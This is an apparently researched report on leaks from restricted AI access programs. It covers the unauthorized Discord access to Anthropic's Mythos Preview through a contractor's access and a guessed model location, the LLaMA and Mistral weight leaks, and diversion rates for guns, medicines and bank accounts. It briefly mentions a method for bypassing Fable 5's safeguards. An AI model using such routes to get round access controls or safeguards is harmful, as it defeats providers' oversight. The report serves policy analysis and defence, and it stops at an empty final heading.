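Anthropic went further with Project Glasswing, an earlier program that gave selected organizations the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive work. Its agreements with those organizations initially included confidentiality protections. US Representative Josh Gottheimer objected in a letter, published in his office's release *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*. He pointed out that the program included only about 40 companies, while many others also had vulnerabilities, and urged Anthropic to let members share what they found.

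In May 2026 Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, including with other companies' security teams, regulators, the media and the public (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). Anthropic said the partners themselves had initially asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared becoming targets.

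According to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, partners still had to follow responsible disclosure norms, which typically give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Under this policy, each partner decides whether code is safe to share, and the recipient doesn't need Anthropic's approval. The policy makes sense for a flaw in widely used software, because limiting knowledge of it to 40 or 50 companies leaves everyone else exposed. It's harder to justify for an attack tool, because a company that has the patch usually doesn't need the tool.

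### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given vetted security companies information about flaws in Microsoft's software before the patches come out, so that they can protect their customers sooner. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement. The material they receive has included proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw is real and can be a large part of an exploit.

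In 2012, Microsoft publicly blamed a MAPP member for a leak. On March 15, two days after patching a Windows flaw, Microsoft learned of public code that used the flaw to crash computers. Writing for Microsoft, Wee (2012) acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the details appeared to match what MAPP members had received. According to SecurityWeek, the code also contained markers used by Microsoft's security response center.

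In May 2012, Wee announced in *MAPP Update* that Microsoft had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from the program for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. According to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*, Microsoft did not explain how it had traced the leak or exactly what the company had done. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether DPTech published the code itself or passed it to someone who did.

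In 2021, Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). A global hacking campaign followed, and Microsoft blamed it on a Chinese espionage group.

In the 2025 case, hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. The flaws affected only servers that customers ran themselves, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). Some of the intruders then installed ransomware.

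The timing made people suspect MAPP. In Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research program, said members were notified of the flaw on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft released its patch on July 8, but the attackers already had an exploit that bypassed it, according to Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*. Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the advance details.

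That is a reasonable inference from the dates, but the attackers could also have found the flaws themselves or learned about them from someone outside the program. Microsoft investigated, and in August its spokesperson David Cuddy said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause."

By then Microsoft had changed the program for members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. China has had such a law since 2021, with a 48-hour deadline. The affected members no longer get proof-of-concept code, which is close to an exploit. Instead, they get a general written description when the patch comes out. They have therefore lost their head start, and their customers may have to wait longer for protection.

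An AI company's partner, such as a security firm, could give a client a description of the flaw and a patch, and withhold the exploit unless the client needs it to confirm the problem. Reporting laws are a harder problem, because they may require even a trustworthy recipient to pass the material on.

### One customer's copy of Shellter Elite

Shellter Elite helps penetration testers get their software past a client's antivirus. Its developers, the Shellter Project, vet the companies that buy it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries*, they said this vetting had prevented misuse from February 2023, when they launched an earlier version, Pro Plus, until the spring of 2025.

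The developers released version 11.0 on April 16. Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* reports that, according to dates stored in malware samples, criminals were using it by April 27, 11 days later. By May 16 someone was advertising it on a forum. Criminals used it to hide three well-known infostealers from antivirus software. They spread some through comments on YouTube gaming videos and others through fake sponsorship offers to people who make such videos.

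The samples Elastic listed probably all came from one copy of Shellter, because they had the same license expiry date, April 17, 2026. The Shellter Project later confirmed that a company had leaked its copy soon after buying it, according to SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks*. Neither account establishes whether someone at the company leaked it on purpose.

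The developers couldn't identify the customer until Elastic published its findings and gave them samples, more than two months after the first known use. They complained that Elastic had kept quiet for months, and said that only an unrelated delay had stopped them from sending the same customer a more powerful version. A vendor can therefore vet a customer properly and still keep supplying them after they leak the product, because nobody has told the vendor about the leak.

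Each copy of Shellter carried license information, which helped its developers trace it, and the software was designed to stop working when the license expired. Code that a model writes for a tester normally has no such identifying information or expiry date. An AI provider that retains outputs could search them for code used in an attack, but it would first need a sample, and the attacker may have rewritten the code.

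Even with the expiry date, Elastic expected the leaked version to keep circulating and more advanced attackers to copy its features into their own tools. But leaked tools can become rarer. Fortra makes Cobalt Strike, a penetration-testing tool that criminals have long used. It reported an 80% fall in the copies it saw in circulation, and partly credited a long-running police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency.

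### Could recipients have found it elsewhere?

One argument for looser sharing rules is that a leaked output does little harm, because a determined recipient could have obtained the same material anyway. This is mostly right for general explanations. The argument is also fairly strong for an exploit against a flaw that already has a patch, at least if the recipient is skilled. The code in the 2012 leak could only crash a computer, and it became public two days after the patch, when a capable attacker could have studied the patch instead.

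The reply is much weaker for unknown flaws, because there is no patch to study. More than half of the Linux kernel flaws that researchers exploited with GPT-6 Cyber were unknown. Without the exploit, a recipient would have had to find the flaw first. A public model might not have helped, since OpenAI's general-purpose model completed almost none of the advanced requests in the company's test. The recipient could still have tried another company's model or disguised the request, but both take effort and may fail.

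People are finding more flaws. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft paid $20 million to security researchers in biggest-ever bug bounty payout*, reports that AI tools helped to drive a surge in the vulnerabilities that researchers reported to Microsoft. Many people searching the same software with similar models should sometimes find the same flaws, but the number of reports doesn't show how often this happens. A more useful figure would be the share of leaked flaws that someone else found independently before the leak did any damage.

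An attacker may gain a lot from learning of a flaw early, even if they would have found it eventually. If a MAPP member did leak the SharePoint details, the attackers had them up to two weeks before the patch came out. Without the leak, they might have found the same flaws in September, when many of the 400 victims would have installed the patch.

The reply fits the Shellter case less well. Criminals already had other ways to hide malware, but several groups adopted the leaked copy within weeks, presumably because they preferred it to what they had, and somebody thought it worth selling. Elastic also found Shellter's protections more thorough than those of most malware.

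How much a leaked output helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker could already do. An intelligence agency with its own exploit developers might save a few weeks by using a leaked exploit. A teenager who can run a program but not write one may have had no other way to carry out the same attack.

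## How have outsiders reached restricted AI models?

In three publicly known cases, outsiders gained access to a whole AI model that its developer had meant for a chosen group. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and an unreleased model from the French company Mistral in 2024. The Mythos case is the closest to a leak from a verified-access tier, because Anthropic had chosen who could use the model and was restricting it due to its hacking ability.

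### The first two weeks of Mythos Preview

Fortune (2026) reported in March that, before launching Mythos, Anthropic had left what looked like a draft announcement of the model in a publicly accessible store of documents, along with thousands of other unpublished files. Two outside researchers separately found the material. The leak exposed information about the model but didn't let anyone run it.

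According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 along with Project Glasswing, through which it shared the model with eight large companies (including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase) and about 40 other organizations.

Two weeks later, on April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using the model since the day it was announced. The channel's members look for information about unreleased AI models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report. If the start date is right, the access lasted at least 14 days.

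Schappert's opinion piece *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (2026) dates both Mythos Preview's debut and the group's first access to February, which is almost certainly a mistake. Anthropic's risk assessment of the model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), is dated April 7, and Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) gives that date for both events.

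### How much of the story is confirmed?

Much of the account comes from one unnamed person. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes several paragraphs of the Bloomberg article, indicates that this person was the contractor whose access the group used. The contractor was well placed to know what happened but had an obvious reason to make it sound harmless.

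| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment | Anthropic |
| Anthropic had no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems | Anthropic |
| The group could use Mythos in April | Bloomberg, which saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration |
| The group started on April 7 and used the model regularly | The unnamed person, perhaps with some support from the documents |
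| The group combined a contractor's access with a guess about the model's location | The unnamed person |
| The group sent no cybersecurity prompts | The unnamed person |
| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | The unnamed person |

The group very probably gained access to the model, because it showed Bloomberg the model working and Anthropic didn't deny the report. Anthropic's statement didn't confirm that anyone had gained access, however.

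The evidence that the group did nothing harmful is much weaker, because a demonstration on one day can't show what the group asked the model on the other 13. Anthropic or the vendor could check this if they kept the prompts, but Anthropic's April statement didn't mention any prompts.

### A contractor's access and a guess

According to Bloomberg, the contractor had worked for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, and through that work was allowed to use some of Anthropic's models and evaluation software. The group then guessed where to find Mythos from what it knew about how Anthropic had set up earlier models. Some of that knowledge came from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to several AI developers.

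Other outlets retold this differently:

- Tech Brew mentions only the guess, which makes it sound as if anyone could have got in.
- SiliconANGLE reports that the group used the contractor's credentials, whereas the Bloomberg text refers more loosely to the contractor's access.
- According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the contractor opened the model to colleagues. Bloomberg describes the users as members of a chat group.

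All three accounts are based on Bloomberg's report, so its wording is the best guide. Bloomberg describes a mix of tactics that relied on the contractor's permission as well as the guess. The report doesn't make clear whether the others logged in as the contractor or reached the model some other way.

We also don't know which company the contractor worked for, because Bloomberg withheld the name for security reasons. Bloomberg named Mercor only as the source of the leaked details, which doesn't mean that Mercor was the vendor.

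David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies. That number is a plausible guess, since 50 organizations with 40 users each would make 2,000, but it doesn't explain this leak very well. The reported route went through a firm that tests models for Anthropic, so the same thing could have happened if Glasswing had had only five members. A developer that wants outsiders to test a model has to give them access, and they may not be on the list of approved customers.

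Hart (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* that Anthropic should have expected somebody to try such a guess, because the Mercor breach was public before Mythos came out. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Hart that the failure was "entirely imaginable" and of a kind the security industry has routinely dealt with for 20 years.

An unpredictable location would have slowed the group down. Checking whether each user has permission to run each model is a better defense, because then knowing the location doesn't help. The reporting doesn't establish whether Anthropic or the vendor had such a check. It may have been missing, or the contractor's permission may have been broader than intended.

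### What the group did, and who noticed

The group reportedly used Mythos for tasks such as building simple websites. The unnamed person said the members wanted to play with new models and cause no damage, and avoided cybersecurity prompts so Anthropic wouldn't notice them. If so, the leak did little or no direct harm, but only because the people who got in didn't intend any. Pia Hüsch, a researcher at the British think tank RUSI, told Hart that the lack of serious consequences seemed "a bit lucky."

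The Discord group had a member with working access to Anthropic's systems, and a spy agency would have needed something similar. The group's success therefore doesn't show that China must already have the model, although Lindner concluded that it must if a random Discord group could get it. Hüsch made the point more carefully, saying that many people would want a model like this and some of them have a great deal of money.

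A reporter revealed the access. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report claiming unauthorized access," which suggests that the company learned of the problem from Bloomberg, though it didn't say so. Olejnik pointed out that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models, and Hart concluded that the company evidently wasn't watching closely enough. Hart is probably right, given how few people were supposed to have the model.

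However, the group's requests may have looked normal. Someone whose job is to evaluate models might well ask one to build a website. A filter for attack code would have flagged nothing. To catch the group, Anthropic would have had to notice that this contractor wasn't supposed to be using Mythos, or that several people were sharing one person's access.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results of its investigation, so we can't say when the group lost access, whether the vendor faced any consequences, or what Anthropic changed. On June 2, six weeks after the Bloomberg report, Anthropic was offering Mythos to 150 more organizations, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). That would roughly quadruple the number of approved organizations.

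### Hosted access and weights

The Discord group had hosted access to Mythos, which means that users send prompts to a model running on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the group had a copy of the model. If the developer closes the connection, users keep their old answers but can't get new ones.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see the prompts, block a request or withdraw the model. They can also train the model further, for example to stop it from refusing requests.

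Model weight files are easy to move. The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly a developer can cut off hosted access. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). If Anthropic had given its partners the weights of Mythos 5, it could only have asked them to delete the files and trusted them to do it.

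Cutting off everyone also stopped the legitimate users. A developer that knows which account or vendor is leaking access can cut off only that one. In the Mythos Preview case, Anthropic could presumably have done this on the first day if it had known about the group.

### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on February 24, 2023. Meta offered the weights under a noncommercial license to researchers at universities, governments, civil society organizations and company laboratories, and approved applicants case by case.

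On March 3, a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent also pass the file on to others, so there is no central server to shut down. The same day, someone suggested adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth.

Meta checked who its applicants were, but each approved researcher received a complete copy of the model, so one person sharing a copy was enough to give outsiders access. The public record doesn't establish who shared it.

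Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it defended its approach to releasing the model. On March 20 it asked GitHub to remove a program that downloaded the weights from another site, and GitHub complied the next day. The removal made the files slightly harder to find but did not affect copies that people already had. By then the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop.

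In June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta, criticizing it for taking so few precautions. A month later, Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Meta said then that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the original model. Even if it had approved only a fraction of them, leaks would have been very hard to prevent.

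The LLaMA leak gave outsiders a model that was capable for its time, but it didn't exempt them from safeguards the way a verified-access tier does. Meta hadn't trained LLaMA to refuse harmful requests, so approved researchers and outsiders had the same model.

### Mistral, 2024

On January 28, 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. People who tried it noticed that it performed very well and that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models.

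Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was the company's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said Mistral had built the model on top of Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers, and had finished the main part of the training on the day it released another model, Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B came out in late September 2023, so the customers could have had the leaked model for at most about four months before it became public.

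Someone had quantized the uploaded copy, storing its weights as less precise numbers to make the files smaller. Quantization usually makes a model's answers slightly worse, but it lets people run the model on cheaper computers.

Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a file. A watermark may help a developer find out who leaked a model, but it doesn't stop leaked copies from working. Mistral made no public effort to have the copy taken down. Mensch commented on its Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

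Mistral had little reason to worry about the leak because the model was already old by its standards, and the company released a stronger one, Mistral Large, a month later. A company would have more reason to worry if its leaked model could write exploits for unpatched software. Releasing a better model makes the old one less valuable to competitors, but criminals can still use the old one against any software it can break.

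### The three cases compared

| | Mythos Preview | LLaMA | Mistral's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved group | About 50 organizations | Researchers approved case by case; number unknown | "A few selected customers" |
| What failed | A contractor's access reached further than it should have | Someone shared a copy | A customer's employee shared a copy |
| What outsiders got | Hosted access | Weights | Weights |
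| Time to leak | Same day, by the group's account | One week | At most about four months |
| Time until the public knew | Two weeks | Same day | Same day; Mistral confirmed it after three |
| What the developer could undo | Future use | Some download links | Very little |

Limiting Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations didn't keep outsiders away for long. It reportedly leaked faster than LLaMA, even though Meta was giving complete copies of LLaMA to researchers worldwide. There are only three cases, each a different kind of failure, so the difference in speed may well be a coincidence. It is still a reason to doubt that a short customer list protects a model much if suppliers can also reach it.

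Developers learned soonest about the leaks of LLaMA and the Mistral model, which were posted publicly, but they could do least about those leaks. The Discord group had a strong reason to keep its access secret, because Anthropic could have ended it as soon as it found out. Leaks of hosted access are probably underrepresented among the known cases for the same reason.

None of the three cases shows an applicant deceiving a provider with a forged passport or a shell company. In the Mistral case, at least, the developer knew who its customers were, and an employee of one of them leaked the model. This is an ordinary insider problem, except that the employee could hand over the entire model at once.

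### Has a verified tier leaked since?

No leak from OpenAI's Daybreak, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or a similar tier appears to have become public between April and early December 2026.

The June shutdown may look like a case of outsiders reaching a restricted model, because it involved Mythos 5 and reports of Chinese access. According to a report by the news site Semafor, cited by Nolan, the US government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the method that Amazon's researchers found for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the method was narrow.

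Fable 5 was a public model. Even if the suspicion was right, the group would have been evading its safeguards without using anyone's approved account, so this wasn't a leak from a verified tier.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that the tiers are secure. The Mythos Preview leak became public because someone involved talked to a reporter, and a person using an approved account to write exploits would be much less likely to do that.

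## How much leaks from identity checks on guns, medicines and bank accounts?

Verified-access tiers are too new to have a measured leak rate. Guns, prescription medicines and bank accounts have had identity checks for decades, and researchers and governments have tried to estimate how much gets past them.

Some of the estimates seem to contradict each other because they have different denominators. Fewer than 1 in 100 handguns sold in California are recovered by police in connection with a crime. When US police submit guns for tracing, investigators can identify a buyer for about 80% of them, nearly always someone who bought from a licensed dealer.

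### Diversion rate and supply share

Suppose shops lawfully sell 1,000,000 of some item in a year, and buyers pass 1,000 of them to people who aren't allowed to have them. The diversion rate, meaning the share of lawful sales that are diverted, is 0.1%. Now suppose misusers stole or made another 1,000, so they hold 2,000 in all. The supply share, meaning the share of misusers' items that came from diverted sales, is 50%.

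A seller who wants to know how many customers to distrust needs the diversion rate. The supply share gives an upper limit on how much misuse a perfect check would prevent, since misusers might turn to another source. The supply share can also change while buyers behave as before. If misusers learned to make the item themselves and held 10,000 of them, the supply share would fall to 10%, but the diversion rate would still be 0.1%.

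Leak rates also depend on whether they count people or items, and over what period. Even if one patient in five has at some point given away a pill, patients could be giving away far less than 1% of all pills.

### Guns

A licensed gun dealer in the United States must identify the buyer and get a background check. The best-known way around this is a straw purchase, which ATF, the federal firearms bureau, describes as buying a gun for someone who is prohibited from having one. Even a check that works perfectly can fail to stop this, because the buyer is a real person with a clean record. The migrant workers who reportedly passed Anthropic's ID check on behalf of Russian customers did much the same thing.

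California has the best data for estimating a diversion rate because its law requires nearly all gun transfers, including private sales, to go through licensed dealers. Robinson, McCort and colleagues (2024) tracked about 4.3 million handguns and 2.7 million rifles and shotguns through the state's records in *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery*. Police recovered about 0.8% of the handguns in crimes between 2010 and 2021, and 0.24% of the rifles and shotguns between 2014 and 2021. For the recovered handguns, the median time from last known purchase to recovery was about two years.

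The 0.8% could be too high or too low as a diversion rate. It includes guns whose buyers committed the crime themselves and guns stolen from honest owners. (A handgun reported stolen was about nine times as likely to turn up in a crime at any given time.) But it leaves out diverted guns that the police never found. Most of the recoveries were for weapons offenses, such as carrying a gun illegally. Police recovered 3,935 of the handguns in violent crimes, or about 0.09% of those sold.

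One way to estimate the supply share is to ask criminals where they got their guns, as the federal government did in a 2016 survey of prisoners. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) reports that 21% of prisoners had a gun with them during their offense. Of those, 90% had not got it from a retail source, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which published the survey. FOX 9's *Many guns used by criminals bought on black market, study shows* reports that 43% got the gun on the street or the black market, more than 25% got it from family or friends or as a gift, and 6% stole it.

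The prisoners were describing the last time the gun changed hands, so their answers don't show that the check at the gun shop hardly matters. A trace goes back toward the first sale. If a woman buys a pistol in a shop for her cousin, who sells it on the street, the buyer who later goes to prison will say he got it on the street, but a trace would lead to the woman. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports that 80% of the guns police submitted for tracing in 2023 were traced to a known purchaser. In traces from 2022 and 2023, the purchaser and the person found with the gun were different people in 56% of cases and the same person in 13%. In the other 31%, nobody knew who had last had the gun.

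Those traces don't show what share of crime guns came from straw purchases, because a gun stolen from its owner 15 years after the sale also has a purchaser who differs from the person found with it. Combining two datasets doesn't give the share either. *Predicting Short Time-to-Crime Guns* analyzed 380,619 recovered crime guns from California, and Robinson and colleagues, covering the same years, found about 45,000. Dividing the smaller number by the larger gives 12%, but the larger includes guns that police merely found, and the smaller leaves out guns without a matching sale record.

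ATF treats a short time between sale and crime as a sign of trafficking, especially if it is under three years. The national median fell from 4.2 years in 2017 to 2.1 in 2021, then rose to 2.9 in 2023. The Justice Department took the overall drop as evidence that illegal trafficking had grown along with lawful sales. That may be right, but a surge in sales would shorten the median because more of the guns in circulation would be new, even if buyers were no more likely to divert them.

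### A few large cases

ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used* also draws on a survey of agents about trafficking investigations they opened between 2017 and 2021. It covers 8,373 investigations in which agents identified how the guns were moving. Straw purchasers appeared in 39.5% of them, unlicensed private dealers in 40.7%, and thefts from licensed dealers in 17.3%. Licensed dealers themselves were trafficking in only 1.6%. Some investigations fell into several categories. The percentages depend on what ATF has the authority to investigate and chooses to pursue. For example, it generally leaves thefts from private homes to local police, so the 7.9% it reports for thefts from private individuals is probably too low.

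According to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*, the median trafficking case involved four guns, but 55 of the 7,779 cases with a gun count involved more than 250 each. Those cases, under 1% of the total, accounted for about 59% of all the trafficked guns, though agents had to estimate some of the counts. Cases with a straw purchaser averaged 11 guns, and cases with a corrupt licensed dealer averaged 57.

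The classic figure on concentration among dealers comes from ATF, which reported in 2000 that 1.2% of dealers accounted for 57% of the crime guns traced to active dealers in 1998. Such old figures are still used partly because federal restrictions on sharing trace records have prevented most detailed research since the early 2000s, as *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* (Laqueur, McCort and colleagues, 2023) explains.

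A shop that sells more guns will have more of them traced, even if its customers are no worse than anyone else's. Robinson and colleagues accounted for sales volume and still found differences between dealers. For each additional percentage point of a dealer's sales that had become crime guns within the year, the handguns it sold later were 22% more likely to turn up in a crime at any given time. Their study doesn't establish whether those dealers were careless, dishonest or located where straw purchasers like to shop.

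The number of guns a person bought was a less reliable warning. People who had bought two to 12 handguns in the previous year were less likely than people who had bought none to have their next one turn up in a crime. The risk rose only for those who had bought more than 12. Many frequent buyers are presumably collectors.

Diversion is so concentrated that changing one shop's practices can reduce it substantially. *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals* (Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli, 2006) examines a store that had sold more than half of the guns Milwaukee police recovered from criminals soon after sale. In 1999, after bad publicity, the store stopped selling small, cheap handguns, and the number of newly sold guns recovered from criminals across the city fell by 44%. A drop that large is hard to dismiss, even though the study covered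 one store in one city and the change was not randomly assigned.

### Medicines

A pharmacist who dispenses a strong painkiller checks that a doctor prescribed it to a named patient. The most common way around this check is for the patient to give some of the pills to someone else, which requires no deception. Others get overlapping prescriptions from several doctors, a practice known as "doctor shopping".

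Congress requires the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to estimate the diversion of five opioids each year. The DEA's notice in the Federal Register (2025) explains how it did this for 2026:

1. It collected prescription records from 34 states and territories, covering about a third of the US population.
2. It counted the people whose prescriptions had at least one of three warning signs: opioids from three or more prescribers within 90 days, a very high daily dose, or payment entirely in cash.
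3. It projected the share of such people to 2026 and multiplied it by the drug sales it expected nationwide.
4. It added the thefts and losses that companies in the supply chain had reported.

The estimate was about 347 kilograms of oxycodone and 143 kilograms of hydrocodone. Pain News Network's *Illicit Use of Rx Opioids Down Significantly* gives these as diversion rates of 0.69% and 0.53%. Reported thefts and losses made up only about an eighth of each total, and the rest depends on the warning signs.

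The warning signs are a poor measure of diversion because they can flag patients who divert nothing and they miss most casual sharing. A patient who has no insurance and pays cash may take every pill as directed, and the DEA acknowledges that it would have to investigate before concluding that anyone had diverted pills. A patient with one doctor, a normal dose and good insurance who gives ten leftover tablets to a brother shows none of the three signs.

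That sharing is common. *Medication Sharing, Storage, and Disposal Practices for Opioid Medications Among US Adults* (Kennedy-Hendricks et al., 2016) surveyed people who had recently been prescribed opioids, and about one in five said they had at some point shared them. This is about 30 times the DEA's rate for oxycodone. The figures are compatible because the survey counted people who had ever shared, even once, while the DEA estimated the fraction of the drug diverted in one year.

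The supply share is much higher than either. In the federal drug survey for 2019, about half of the people who had misused prescription painkillers said they got the most recent ones from a friend or relative. More than a third got them from a healthcare provider, mostly through a prescription of their own. In the latest survey, for 2025, 2.0 million people had misused prescription painkillers in the past month and 1.3 million had misused prescription stimulants, according to the *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* from SAMHSA, the US agency for substance abuse and mental health. The DEA's five estimates don't include stimulants, so there is no DEA diversion rate to compare with the stimulant figure.

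A diversion rate below 1% can still matter. By a rough calculation, the DEA's estimates for oxycodone and hydrocodone equal about 49 million 10-milligram tablets a year. Divided among 2.0 million people, that is about two tablets each per month, which seems low for people who misuse painkillers regularly. This is another reason to suspect that the DEA's estimates are too low, but it isn't proof, because some of those people misuse their own prescriptions or take other drugs.

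States have tried to reduce doctor shopping with databases that record every prescription for a controlled drug. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) compares states that adopted these databases at different times and under different rules. Doctor shopping fell where the law required doctors to check the database before prescribing, but the study found no effect where checking was optional. The databases also don't record what patients do with the pills at home, so they do little to stop people sharing them with family.

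### Bank accounts

People get around banks' identity checks mainly by using money mules, who lend or sell their verified accounts. There is no good estimate of the share of accounts diverted this way, because banks can count only the mule accounts they catch. A bank that catches twice as many may have twice as many mules, or it may just be looking harder.

The best-known figure in this field measures how much is intercepted, not how much leaks. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze much less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably around 0.2%. In the example of the 1,000 diverted items, the equivalent figure would be the share of those items that someone recovered.

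The 0.2% is very uncertain, mostly because criminals don't report their income. The same UN report put all criminal proceeds at 3.6% of the world's economic output, with a range from 2.3% to 5.5%, so the total alone could be off by half. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) gave a higher figure for the European Union, estimating that authorities provisionally seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. The two estimates cover different places, years and kinds of money, but both suggest that about 98% or more is never seized.

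A low interception rate doesn't prove that the checks are useless, because the total seized doesn't include money that the checks kept out of the banks. Some criminals keep their money in cash because they expect a bank to ask questions, and some never find a mule. The rate does show that the authorities rarely recover criminal money once it is inside the system.

The table puts the three regimes side by side.

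| | Guns | Medicines | Bank accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Buyer's identity and criminal record | Prescription for a named patient | Customer's identity |
| Main route around it | Straw purchase, private resale | Sharing with friends and relatives | Money mules |
| Best available rate | About 0.8% of handguns sold in California later recovered in a crime | 0.69% of oxycodone, by the DEA's estimate | No diversion rate; perhaps 0.2% of laundered money intercepted |
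| What an intervention changed | New crime guns fell 44% in Milwaukee after one store changed what it sold | Doctor shopping fell, but only where doctors had to check the database | Mentioning the rules or penalties did not make firms that form shell companies ask for more identification |

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An approved AI user is in some ways more like a gun dealer than a gun buyer. A buyer gets one gun, but a dealer passes a check once and then has continuing access to something that others want, as an AI user does within the usage limits. The figures on corrupt dealers may therefore be a better guide than the figures on guns.

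ATF's survey found 136 trafficking investigations involving licensed dealers over five years. In 2017, the United States had about 80,000 licensed gun dealers and manufacturers, not counting pawnbrokers. If each investigation involved one licensee, about 0.17% of these licensees came under investigation for trafficking in five years, or roughly one in 2,900 each year. This rate is between the one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 used earlier to illustrate the share of rogue testers. The true rate of trafficking among dealers is presumably higher, since ATF doesn't catch everyone.

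At that rate, a provider with 10,000 approved users would have three or four a year who deliberately divert their access. Many more might occasionally share it as a favor to a friend. The survey of patients suggests that law-abiding people readily share something they were given under their own name if they think it helps. But most people have a friend or relative who has been in pain, and very few have one who needs an exploit, so a sharing rate of one in five is probably far too high for a cybersecurity tier. It may be closer to the rate at which colleagues inside an approved firm share a login.

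Another difference is that a model's output can be copied, so the share of outputs that leak is a poor measure of the harm. A pill is gone once somebody swallows it. A gun can be reused, and the Justice Department reports that 14% of the pistols police recovered and traced between 2019 and 2023 had been used in more than one shooting, but only one person can hold it at a time. If approved users of a model passed on one exploit in 10,000, the diversion rate would be only 0.01%, but that exploit could reach every criminal who wanted it.

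AI providers will probably catch diversion sooner than gun dealers do, because they can log every request as it happens, at least for customers whose data they retain. A gun dealer fills in a form at the sale and normally learns nothing more unless the police trace the gun, often years later.

Banks log every transaction, yet only a tiny share of criminal money is intercepted, so AI providers' logs are no reason to expect them to catch most leaked access. An AI provider can see an approved customer's activity but may not know who it is for, like a bank looking at a money mule's account. Evidence from prescription databases also suggests that records aren't enough unless someone is required to check them before more drugs are supplied.

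Penalties probably deter straw purchases of guns more than they deter lending AI accounts. ATF referred 5,826 people for prosecution in its 2017–2021 cases, and about 68% of them were convicted. Of those who went to prison, about a third received two years or less, the most common range. Someone who lends out an AI account will usually lose only the account, unless the borrower commits a crime or the provider sues. That should make lending more common than straw purchases among people with the same opportunity. However, ATF made referrals in only about 35% of its cases, so even a gun trafficker under investigation had a fair chance of avoiding prosecution.

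### Which numbers to use for AI

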